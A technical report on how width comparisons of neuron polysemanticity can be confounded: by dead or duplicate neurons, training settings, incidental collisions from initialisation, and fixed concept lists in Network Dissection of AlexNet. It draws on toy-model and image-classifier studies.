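# Confounds in comparing neuron polysemanticity across networks of different width

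## What it means to compare neurons across widths

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. It complicates interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs from its internals, because a neuron is more useful in an explanation if it responds to only one recognisable thing. Researchers therefore want to know whether the problem eases or worsens as networks grow. They can compare a narrow network with a wide one by counting the neurons in each that respond to a single thing, but the counts can differ for reasons unrelated to how many things each neuron responds to.

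### Neurons, features and concepts

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a learned offset (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer outputs a list of numbers, called its activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of that list. For convolutional networks that classify images, this report uses "neuron" to mean one channel, a single pattern detector applied across the whole image (papers in that field usually write "unit"). Width is the number of neurons in a layer.

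It isn't obvious that single coordinates are worth studying. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could rotate the axes of a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word inside a language model), undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate means something different. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and gives training some incentive to align meaningful properties with the axes. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for such axes.

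A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but a more precise definition is hard to give. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which would admit odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, which would exclude some unfamiliar chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might rely on. They settled loosely on properties that would reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem than usual when comparing networks of different widths, because the definition already assumes that large enough networks have a dedicated neuron for each feature.

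A concept is the human counterpart of a feature. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines it as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. Researchers use concepts as labels. Outside toy experiments, nobody has a list of a network's features, so researchers check neurons against concepts and hope that the concepts roughly match the features.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how to test whether such a neuron is responding to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness.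 The test is to generate many images that strongly activate the neuron and check whether other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, appear among them. For neurons of this sort, only cats and cars appeared.

### Superposition and the case for spare width

Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemanticity. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles to each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest possible case, in which a single number stores two features that are each either on or off. The number is feature A minus feature B. A ReLU recovers A from the positive values, and a ReLU applied to the negated number recovers B. The scheme fails only when both features are on and cancel to zero. If each is on independently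 with probability *p*, that happens on a fraction *p*² of inputs, or one in ten thousand when *p* is 1 per cent. The scheme therefore rarely fails when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

Such arrangements emerge from training without being built in. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

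If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that a layer with at least as many neurons as features can give each feature its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. The nonlinearity then favours aligning those directions with individual neurons, so spare width should make neurons less polysemantic.

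The argument assumes that the set of represented features stays the same as the layer grows, which may not hold. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) assigns each feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies, from 0 to 1. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, with sparse enough inputs, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance exceeds a threshold λ. It gets no capacity if its importance is below 2λ/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the kurtosis of the inputs (a measure of how heavy-tailed they are, typically high for sparse inputs). Features with importance between the two thresholds share dimensions. With *k* = 21, for example, the upper threshold is ten times the lower one.

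Widening the layer lowers λ, which moves both edges of the band down. Some features that used to share get a dimension of their own, while features that the narrower layer ignored start sharing. If importance falls off as a power of rank, the formula gives roughly the same fraction of dedicated dimensions at every width until the features run out. This is one toy model with a convenient activation function, so I wouldn't rely on the exact result, but it shows that previously ignored features can take up the extra neurons.

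### Why the inference does not run backwards

If the wider network has fewer polysemantic neurons, as expected, one can conclude that superposition has fallen only by assuming that superposition caused the polysemantic responses. Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) distinguishes the two, describing polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as one hypothesis for why it occurs.

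Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that polysemantic responses alone establish neither how many features a layer represents nor the angles between their directions. In one example, they start with two features, each stored on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so a researcher labelling neurons would find two polysemantic ones where there had been none. But there are still only two directions, still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions requires demonstrating that one can recover that many from it.

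A sceptic could reply that the nonlinearity discourages rotated arrangements, which is true. But sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. Chan describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two independent numbers, *x* and *y*. The product equals a quarter of the difference between (*x* + *y*)² and (*x* − *y*)², and the trained network approximates something of that form. Anyone who probes its neurons by varying *x* and *y* separately will find that they respond to both. The problem has exactly two dimensions, so there is no superposition anywhere in it. (One could also say that *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are the natural features and the neurons are perfectly clean, which shows how much a verdict of "polysemantic" depends on the list of properties one brings along.)

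Bricken and colleagues ran into the problem in their own training experiments. They forced activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word:

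- If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
- If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron performs better. This example complicates width comparisons. With three such neurons, the model could distinguish all four features with no loss, using one neuron for each of three features and leaving all three neurons inactive for the fourth. Polysemanticity would then disappear as the layer widened, as the superposition account would lead us to expect, even though the model never had any superposition.

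Polysemantic neurons can arise even in a layer with enough neurons to give every feature its own, because of random initialisation and training. This is called incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in ordinary trained networks. Chan guessed in 2024 that superposition accounts for a substantial fraction, but acknowledged that he had no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models.

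### Three summaries, and what counts as a confound

Studies summarize a layer's neurons with one of three numbers, and one has to know which number a study uses before asking why it changed. The monosemantic share is the fraction of the layer's neurons that are monosemantic. The monosemantic count is the number of monosemantic neurons, with copies counted separately. Concept coverage is the number of different concepts that at least one neuron detects.

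The number of monosemantic neurons, their share of the layer, and the number of different concepts they cover can change in different directions as a layer widens. If a layer of 100 neurons has 40 monosemantic ones and a layer of 200 has 60, the count is 50 per cent higher in the wider layer, but the share is lower, at 30 per cent instead of 40. Coverage could rise or fall. It would fall if the 40 neurons detected 40 different concepts and the 60 detected only 30, with two neurons for each concept. The claim that wider networks are more monosemantic is therefore true by count, false by share, and undecided by coverage. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes toy networks in which the count kept rising with width after the share had peaked.

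A confound here is something that changes with width and alters the measurement without changing how many features share a neuron. Adding 100 dead neurons, which never activate, to the earlier layer with 40 clean neurons out of 100 lowers the share of clean neurons to 20 per cent, although every working neuron behaves as before. Adding a duplicate of each original neuron instead doubles the count of clean neurons to 80 but leaves share and coverage unchanged. Coverage can also mislead, because a clean neuron adds nothing to it if the neuron detects something absent from the researcher's list of concepts.

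Even if a researcher removed every such confound and showed conclusively that fewer features share each neuron in the wider network, the cause could still be something other than reduced superposition, as the counterexamples on the previous pages show.

### Width alone, or everything at once

Experiments also differ in what they enlarge. Jermyn and colleagues designed their toy network so that they could vary the number of neurons on its own. The data always contained 512 features, the network always received them compressed into 64 numbers, and only the hidden layer grew. Widening that layer still adds parameters, because in their main task each extra neuron brings 64 incoming weights, a bias and 512 outgoing weights. Changing "width alone" therefore means keeping depth, data and task fixed while the number of parameters grows.

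Families of released models don't isolate the effect of width. The smallest GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each; the largest has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each and about twelve times as many parameters. If the larger model's neurons look different, the cause could be width, depth or parameter count. A deeper network may compute features that a shallower one doesn't, so the ratio of features to neurons can rise even though every layer has more neurons.

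The distinction helps reconcile claims that seem to conflict. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) hypothesizes that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, which sounds like the opposite of the argument for spare width. Both could be right, because the hypothesis is about the overall scale of models, while the argument for spare width is about one layer with a fixed set of features.

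Most of the evidence on how these comparisons go wrong comes from six cases. Three vary width while keeping the rest of the design largely fixed: toy networks with known features, an image classifier with a widened layer and a fixed list of concepts, and wide networks in which many neurons are removable or duplicates. The other three mainly use model families: counts of neurons that never or rarely fire, scores for machine-written explanations of neurons, and searches for neurons that recur across models of different sizes.

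## Toy networks with known features

In a toy network, the researcher chooses the features and so has a complete list of them. This makes toy networks the easiest place to check whether the number of neurons that respond to only one feature can change for reasons other than having too few neurons for the features. The number can change for other reasons, mainly because of training.

### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

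Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on a decoding task. Each example starts as a list of 512 numbers, one for each feature. Each number has a 63 in 64 chance of being zero, which means the feature is absent, and is otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1, so eight features are present on average. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 numbers into 64, from which the network has to reconstruct the original 512. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

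The compressed input is in superposition, so an absent feature can look faintly present when it overlaps with features that are present. This is called interference, and a good decoder has to distinguish it from real features.

The network has two layers of weights. The first maps the 64 inputs to *m* neurons, each with a bias and a ReLU, and the second maps those neurons to 512 outputs. The input is in superposition at every width, but the network can avoid superposition in its neurons once *m* reaches 512.

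### How the score treats silent neurons

To score a neuron, the researchers present each feature alone at full strength and record the neuron's activation. The score, *r*, is the strongest of these 512 activations divided by their sum:

*r* = max *h*(*F*ⱼ) / (δ + Σ max(0, *h*(*F*ⱼ)))

Here *F*ⱼ is the input that contains only feature *j*, *h* is the neuron's activation, and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. One that responds equally to two features scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic when *r* exceeds 0.999, so its responses to all other features add up to no more than about a thousandth of its strongest response. They acknowledge that the exact cutoff is arbitrary, although the trained network they plotted had a sharp spike of neurons at exactly 1.

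With the constant δ, a neuron that never activates scores 0, because its strongest response is 0 and *r* is 0 divided by 10⁻¹⁰. A dead neuron therefore scores lower than one that responds to everything, though both count as "not monosemantic". The score also ignores the size of the response, so a neuron that activates at one millionth for a single feature and at zero for the rest scores 0.9999 and counts as monosemantic.

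In these experiments, one network with 1,024 neurons, trained at the highest learning rate in its batch, had a group of unused neurons. They had large negative biases and rarely activated even when several features were present. Networks trained at the other learning rates in that batch had no such group. A training setting can therefore lower the share of neurons that are monosemantic by making some neurons rarely activate.

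### What changed as the layer widened

Jermyn and colleagues varied the layer's width from 16 neurons to well over 512. They ran the sweep three times, first with biases that started near zero, then with biases that started near −1, and then with the negative biases and features of unequal frequency. The number of monosemantic neurons rose with width. The loss fell until neurons outnumbered features and then barely improved. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at 512 neurons, one per feature, and declined in wider layers.

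Some of that decline is arithmetic. Suppose a network has 512 features and gives each one exactly one clean neuron. The share of clean neurons is 100 per cent in a layer of 512 neurons, 50 per cent at 1,024 and 25 per cent at 2,048. It halves with each doubling of the layer even though no two features share a neuron. To keep the share constant, the network would have to add more clean neurons for features that already have one.

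The researchers suspect that limited training also contributed. In the widest networks, the number of monosemantic neurons was still rising after the loss had levelled off, and they expect that more training would have increased the share. The effect was stronger when some features were much rarer than others. They think this is because a rare feature contributes so little to the loss that learning it makes no visible difference, even though the network gains a monosemantic neuron. They had already trained every network well past its loss plateau, so the seemingly fair rule of stopping each network at its plateau would have missed even more of these neurons.

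Batch size (the number of examples behind each update of the weights) also differed between widths, according to the appendix, although the experiment was designed to vary width alone. To keep their graphics processors busy, the researchers set the batch size to 2²³ divided by the number of neurons. That gives 131,072 examples per update for a layer of 64 neurons, but only 8,192 for a layer of 1,024. The learning rate stayed at 0.007 throughout. If every network trained for the same number of updates, a layer twice as wide saw half as many examples, and each rare feature half as often. This would aggravate the undertraining that the researchers suspected. Smaller batches also make the updates noisier, but it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the count.

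The sweep still offers some support for the idea that spare width helps. Networks with negative starting biases had many more clean neurons than networks whose biases started near zero, and comparing their losses shows when clean neurons are an advantage:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the two kinds of network reached indistinguishable losses.
- With 256 to 512 neurons, the cleaner networks did slightly worse.
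- Above 512 neurons, the cleaner networks did better.

Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that polysemanticity lets a network handle a task for which it has too few neurons, which seems reasonable. But the starting bias also changed the result of the sweep. When biases started negative, a large fraction of neurons became monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features, which didn't happen when biases started near zero. The apparent effect of width therefore depends on how the biases are initialized.

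### The same width, trained differently

The clearest evidence that training affects polysemanticity comes from networks that all have 1,024 neurons. The researchers started the biases near zero and changed only the learning rate. The networks reached almost the same loss, but higher learning rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates many neurons responded to most of the 512 features, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm those networks had learned.

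The clean neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This makes sense for a decoder, because a negative bias keeps a neuron at zero until its input is strong enough, which filters out the faint signals caused by interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron activated, so there was no gradient to learn from. They added a slow decay that pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned it off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way had many clean neurons at every learning rate tested, including the low ones that had previously given mostly polysemantic layers.

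The exact starting bias matters little as long as it is negative enough. In a sweep over starting biases, 30 to 50 per cent of the neurons were monosemantic when the bias began below roughly minus the square root of the feature frequency (−0.125 for a frequency of 1/64). That share dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero.

Suppose a researcher trains a narrow network at a low learning rate and a wide one at a high rate, and finds more monosemantic neurons in the wide network. The difference in learning rate could account for the whole gap. Comparing losses would not reveal this confound, because networks with very different neurons can reach the same loss. Swapping the learning rates could hide a real effect of width.

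Using the same training recipe at both widths doesn't fully solve the problem, because a recipe can act differently on networks that learn at different speeds. For example, when Jermyn and colleagues made features much rarer, the networks learned more slowly, and the same rate of bias decay removed most of the negative bias before the networks had learned most of the features. This left fewer clean neurons, and slowing the decay brought many of them back. A change in width that slowed learning could plausibly have the same effect, although Jermyn and colleagues didn't test that directly.

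On another task, however, in which the network had to output the features' absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. To become monosemantic, those networks needed a high learning rate or slow bias decay as well as negative starting biases.

The choice of loss function can matter just as much. Shi and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, a network of the same width spread its neurons over all the features, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 of them. This network was short of neurons, unlike the 1,024-neuron decoders, so the loss function determined whether it dropped features or shared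 neurons between them.

### Two neurons for one feature

Among the 1,024-neuron decoders with biases starting near zero, the one with the highest learning rate did best. It had one monosemantic neuron for each of 503 features and two for each of 5 others. The remaining 4 features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, just short of the cutoff. The monosemantic count is therefore 513 and concept coverage is 508 out of 512, but the monosemantic share is only 50 per cent. The share alone makes this network look mediocre, even though it separates nearly every feature.

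Jermyn and colleagues found that paired neurons in a similar network have different functions, so the five pairs may not be duplicates even though they look alike. They plotted the network's output for one feature against that feature's strength, from 0 to 1. A single ReLU neuron can bend this line only once. The network uses the bend to keep the output at zero up to a strength of about 0.4, since an apparent feature that weak is probably interference. Above that, the output has to follow a single straight line, which cannot match the best estimate at every strength.

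A second neuron adds a second bend, at a strength of about 0.8. The output rises steeply between the two bends, as the feature becomes more likely to be real. The output closely tracks the true strength past the second bend. When the researchers made features rarer, so that interference was less common, the bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6, which fits this explanation.

Both neurons in a pair respond to the same feature, so a researcher labeling neurons by feature would give them the same label, and a correlation test might well flag them as copies. But removing one would make the estimate worse. Counting both overstates how many features have a clean neuron, while discarding one as redundant leaves out part of the computation.

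Some neurons in these networks are also polysemantic for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of neurons. With 64 inputs and negative starting biases, each 1,024-neuron network had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, whatever the learning rate, and these responded to many features. There were 33 such neurons with 32 inputs and 130 with 128 inputs. Together they make a nearly linear correction, raising each feature's output slightly in proportion to its apparent strength. A linear map from 64 inputs has at most 64 independent directions, so adding more neurons to this correction would not improve it.

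If the group stays at 65 neurons as the layer grows, its share falls from 6.3 per cent of 1,024 neurons to 3.2 per cent of 2,048, although the same number of neurons is doing the same job. Other neurons also fail the monosemantic test. If about half of the 1,024 neurons are monosemantic, some 450 belong to neither group. Jermyn and colleagues found many neurons with small weights and small biases that contributed little to the output and whose purpose they didn't know. Subtracting the monosemantic share from 100 per cent therefore doesn't give the polysemantic share.

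### Collisions left over from initialisation

Incidental polysemanticity, in which features share a neuron by accident, also decreases as networks get wider. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues named it in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the derivation.

Before training, the weights are random, so some neuron will respond slightly more than the others to, say, dogs. Training strengthens that response. If training also favours having few active neurons, the strongest neuron keeps growing while the others shrink, until it alone represents dogs. If the same neuron started out as the most responsive to aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

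In a network with *m* neurons, any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same most responsive neuron. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that collide in this way is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 512 features, that is about 128 pairs at 1,024 neurons and 32 at 4,096.

Pairs outnumber polysemantic neurons because three features on one neuron make three pairs. If features landed on neurons at random, the 128 pairs would occupy about 92 neurons and the 32 pairs about 29. In the toy model, training breaks up roughly half of the collisions. Its neurons can take negative values, and only its outputs pass through a ReLU. If two features use the same neuron with opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the resulting error, and nothing pushes them apart. If they use it with the same sign, each feature leaks into the other's output, and training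 shrinks one or both weights until the neuron no longer represents both. This leaves about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons.

| Neurons | Expected colliding pairs, 512 features | Expected polysemantic neurons after training | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 64 | 6.3% |
| 2,048 | 64 | 32 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 16 | 0.4% |

Making the layer four times wider cuts the number of polysemantic neurons to a quarter and their share of the layer to a sixteenth. The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. Over that range, the formula predicts that the number of polysemantic neurons falls from 64 to 4. The results followed the predicted trend, and the formula's factor of one quarter seemed fairly accurate.

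Every network in that series had at least one neuron per feature, so none had to divide scarce capacity among features, the mechanism Scherlis and colleagues analysed. Yet a researcher who saw only the neuron counts could easily conclude that extra width was relieving superposition. The shape of the decline might help distinguish neuron shortage from collisions. If shortage were the only cause, polysemanticity should disappear once there were as many neurons as features. Collisions decline much more slowly, and with 512 features it takes about 131,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of colliding pairs to one. But outside toy models, nobody knows the number of features, so the test is hard to apply.

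It is uncertain how well the calculation applies to ordinary networks, because collisions persist easily in the toy model. Each training example contains exactly one feature, so two features that share a neuron never appear together. One reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together and training ran long enough. The reply conceded that the result depends on this assumption but argued that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, and nobody in the exchange had run the experiment.

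The model also relies on a penalty on the total size of the activations, which is not common in practice, according to the report. Without some pressure like this, the hidden layer has no preferred axes, and it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. The opposite-sign trick is another limitation, because a ReLU neuron's output cannot be negative. The report suggests that context could separate two features instead, if they never occur in the same setting.

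The decoders of Jermyn and colleagues provide a rough check on the random calculation. If 512 features were assigned at random to 1,024 neurons, only about 311 would have a neuron to themselves, but in the best run 508 features had at least one monosemantic neuron. These decoders use ReLU neurons and features that occur together, and the best run had no penalty on activations. The two toy models differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible, but as many collisions as random assignment would produce are clearly not inevitable at that width.

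### Specialised neurons at a single width

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that small networks can learn clean neurons, but it doesn't test the effect of width. The experiments that measure specialised neurons vary the activation function and the data, but all use networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons.

Abedsoltan and colleagues use data that comes in clusters, each with its own rule for the answer. Their first experiment has 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. For each cluster, one input direction identifies the cluster and another determines the answer within it. The network is not given cluster labels. They call a neuron specialised if its weights point almost entirely along the two directions that belong to a single cluster (a cosine of at least 0.9). They then compute its monosemanticity score, the fraction of its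 squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

The published averages and histograms of this score cover only some of the neurons. The researchers first keep the "active" neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 per cent of total importance, where importance depends on the size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. ("Active" here doesn't mean having a nonzero activation.) They then keep only the specialised neurons from that set. A statement such as "96 per cent of neurons are monosemantic" would therefore be badly wrong as a description of the whole layer.

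The table shows how much the denominator matters in the first experiment. It counts specialised neurons that receive more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two functions of the input. The last two columns are approximate because they are products of published averages. They are also minimums, because neurons outside the specialised group have no published score.

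| Activation function | Active neurons | Share of specialised | Share of active | Share of all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 66% | 10% | 9.8% |
| GELU | 431 | 46% | 36% | 3.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 96% | 42% | 4.2% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 72% | 41% | 2.5% |

ReGLU looks much cleaner than ReLU among specialised neurons, at 96 per cent against 66. But about 400 neurons pass the test in the ReLU layer, compared with about 170 in the ReGLU layer. A comparison of widths could reverse in the same way if the fraction of active or specialised neurons changed with width.

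The result also depends on the data. A second experiment kept the layer at 4,096 neurons but used 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, with directions that no longer lined up with the input axes. The share of specialised ReLU neurons rose from 66 to 99.5 per cent.

Width does appear in the theoretical part of the paper. For a simplified version of the task, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that each neuron aligns early in training with one randomly chosen cluster if its initial weights are small enough. With *K* clusters, a layer of *K* ln(*K*/η) neurons is enough to keep the chance of missing any cluster to at most η. For 25 clusters and a 1 per cent chance of a miss, that is about 196 neurons.

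Here each neuron is matched to a cluster at random, whereas the collision calculation matches each feature to a neuron. Widening the layer therefore first covers missing clusters and then mostly adds neurons to clusters already covered, raising the average per cluster from 8 in a layer of 200 to 164 in a layer of 4,096. The number of monosemantic neurons could keep growing long after every cluster is covered, with no change in how specialised each neuron is. However, the theorem applies only to the direction of the weights early in training, and a neuron whose weights align with one cluster can still activate on others, as many of the ReLU neurons in the first experiment did.

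## A widened image classifier and a fixed list of concepts

For a network trained on photographs, researchers have to supply a list of concepts and look for neurons that match them. Once a layer's neurons match every concept on the list that they can, extra neurons can only match concepts already covered. The number of different concepts counted then levels off, whatever the new neurons are like.

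This may have happened in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which widened one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Tripling the number of neurons in the layer greatly increased the number of concepts detected in it, but widening it further added almost none.

### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

Network Dissection compares the parts of an image where a neuron responds with the parts where people have marked a concept. The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of labelled images. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

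For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset.
3. Enlarge the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the labelled image, and mark the regions above that level.
4. For each concept, take the total area where the marked regions and the concept overlap, and divide it by the total area that either one covers. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. It is 0 when the two never overlap and 1 when they match exactly.
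5. If the neuron's highest IoU is above 0.04, call it a detector and give it that one concept as its label.

The score for a layer is its number of "unique detectors", which is another name for concept coverage.

Step 2 gives every neuron a marked region of about the same size, which limits how well it can match very large or very small concepts. If a concept covers a tenth of all pixels, a neuron's IoU with it can't exceed 0.05, even when the whole marked region lies inside the concept. No neuron can count as matching a concept that covers more than about an eighth of the pixels, or less than about one pixel in 5,000. These limits are rough, because the method leaves out images that have no label in the concept's category. Still, neurons may be able to match fewer than the 1,197 concepts on the list.

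### One label can hide a second meaning

Suppose cats cover 1 per cent of the pixels in the dataset and cars cover another 1 per cent. A neuron whose marked region lies entirely on cats has an IoU of 0.5 for "cat". If the region is instead split evenly between cats and cars, the IoU is 0.2 for each. That is still five times the required level, so the method labels the neuron "cat" or "car" and counts it as a detector, just as it does a neuron that marks only cats.

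Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron can detect several concepts, but they keep only the best match for each neuron. Their examples include a neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for hidden meanings by extending the method to logical combinations of up to ten concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". They applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to classify scenes. They inspected 128 of the layer's 512 neurons by hand and judged 31 per cent of these to be polysemantic. The best single label for a neuron in that layer had an average IoU of 0.059, so a neuron with an average score would count as a detector.

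A limited list can also make a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic. The best combination Mu and Andreas found for one neuron was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which sound unrelated, but the images all contained vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Another neuron had the single label "bullring" but responded to sports fields in general.

The share of polysemantic neurons also depends on how much of a neuron's activation range the labels cover. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) compares the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations with about 85 per cent over a wider range. Network Dissection uses only the highest activations.

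The number of unique detectors therefore measures how many listed concepts single neurons detect, not how many neurons are monosemantic. It could rise with width even if the proportion of neurons with a second meaning stayed the same or grew.

### From 256 neurons to 2,048

In a preliminary experiment, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. They trained the network on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The widened network was about half a percentage point less accurate than standard AlexNet, but it had many more detectors, both unique and in total. They then tried 1,024 and 2,048 neurons and found no significant further increase in unique detectors.

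The comparison between 256 and 768 neurons doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the researchers also changed the layers that follow. Standard AlexNet passes the fifth layer's output through fully connected layers before it predicts a scene. For the wide version, the researchers removed those layers, averaged each neuron's activation over the image, and connected the averages directly to the scene categories. This more direct connection might make neurons more likely to detect recognisable objects at any width. The researchers compared the wide network with standard AlexNet rather than with a 256-neuron network rebuilt in the same way.

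The rebuilding may also have changed the training by removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. AlexNet uses dropout in fully connected layers that the wide network lacks. When Bau and colleagues removed dropout from standard AlexNet, they found more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise, since copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

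In a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added a network in which they also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. They found more unique detectors throughout the convolutional layers, and accuracy was about half a point higher than the standard network's. The increase therefore seems less likely to be specific to the fifth layer, but this network's final layers had been rebuilt in the same way.

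The plateau from 768 to 2,048 is easier to interpret, because Bau and colleagues appear to have changed only the fifth layer's width over that range. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help to classify scenes.

Zhou and colleagues' warning about Broden allows for another explanation, that its list may lack the concepts the extra neurons detect. A neuron that detects something people would recognise but Broden doesn't include will score badly. They give the corner of a room as an example. They also say that a neuron for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap too little with "chair" to count. If the extra neurons in the widest layers detected things like these, the number of unique detectors would stay flat while the network continued to separate new concepts.

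### How a fixed list produces a plateau

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a layer's neurons can match 100 of the concepts on a list. At every width, 40 per cent of neurons each match one of these concepts, chosen at random, and the rest match nothing. With *C* matchable concepts and *n* matching neurons, the expected coverage is *C*(1 − (1 − 1/*C*)ⁿ). The last column repeats the calculation for a list with 400 matchable concepts.

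| Neurons | Matching neurons | Coverage, 100 concepts | Coverage per neuron, 100 concepts | Coverage, 400 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 25% | 90 |
| 768 | 307 | 95 | 12% | 215 |
| 1,024 | 410 | 98 | 10% | 257 |
| 2,048 | 819 | 100 | 5% | 349 |

With 100 concepts, coverage jumps when the layer triples in width and then barely moves, much as it did in AlexNet. Coverage per neuron falls from 25 to 5 per cent. But a neuron is exactly as likely to match a concept in a layer of 2,048 neurons as in one of 256, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network had reached a limit or that its neurons had become much less interpretable. With 400 concepts, the same neurons produce no plateau over this range.

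In the illustration, the number of matching neurons keeps rising, from 307 to 819, after coverage has levelled off. For AlexNet at 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, Bau and colleagues report only the number of unique detectors. The total number would have helped to explain the plateau, because it would have risen if the new neurons were repeating listed concepts and stayed flat if they matched nothing in Broden.

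Evidence from other networks suggests that multiple neurons often match the same concept. Freiesleben's critical review of claims that single neurons store concepts, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), notes that up to 37 neurons in a ResNet matched "airplane". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses a different labelling method, assigns "dog" to more than 146 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of another ResNet.

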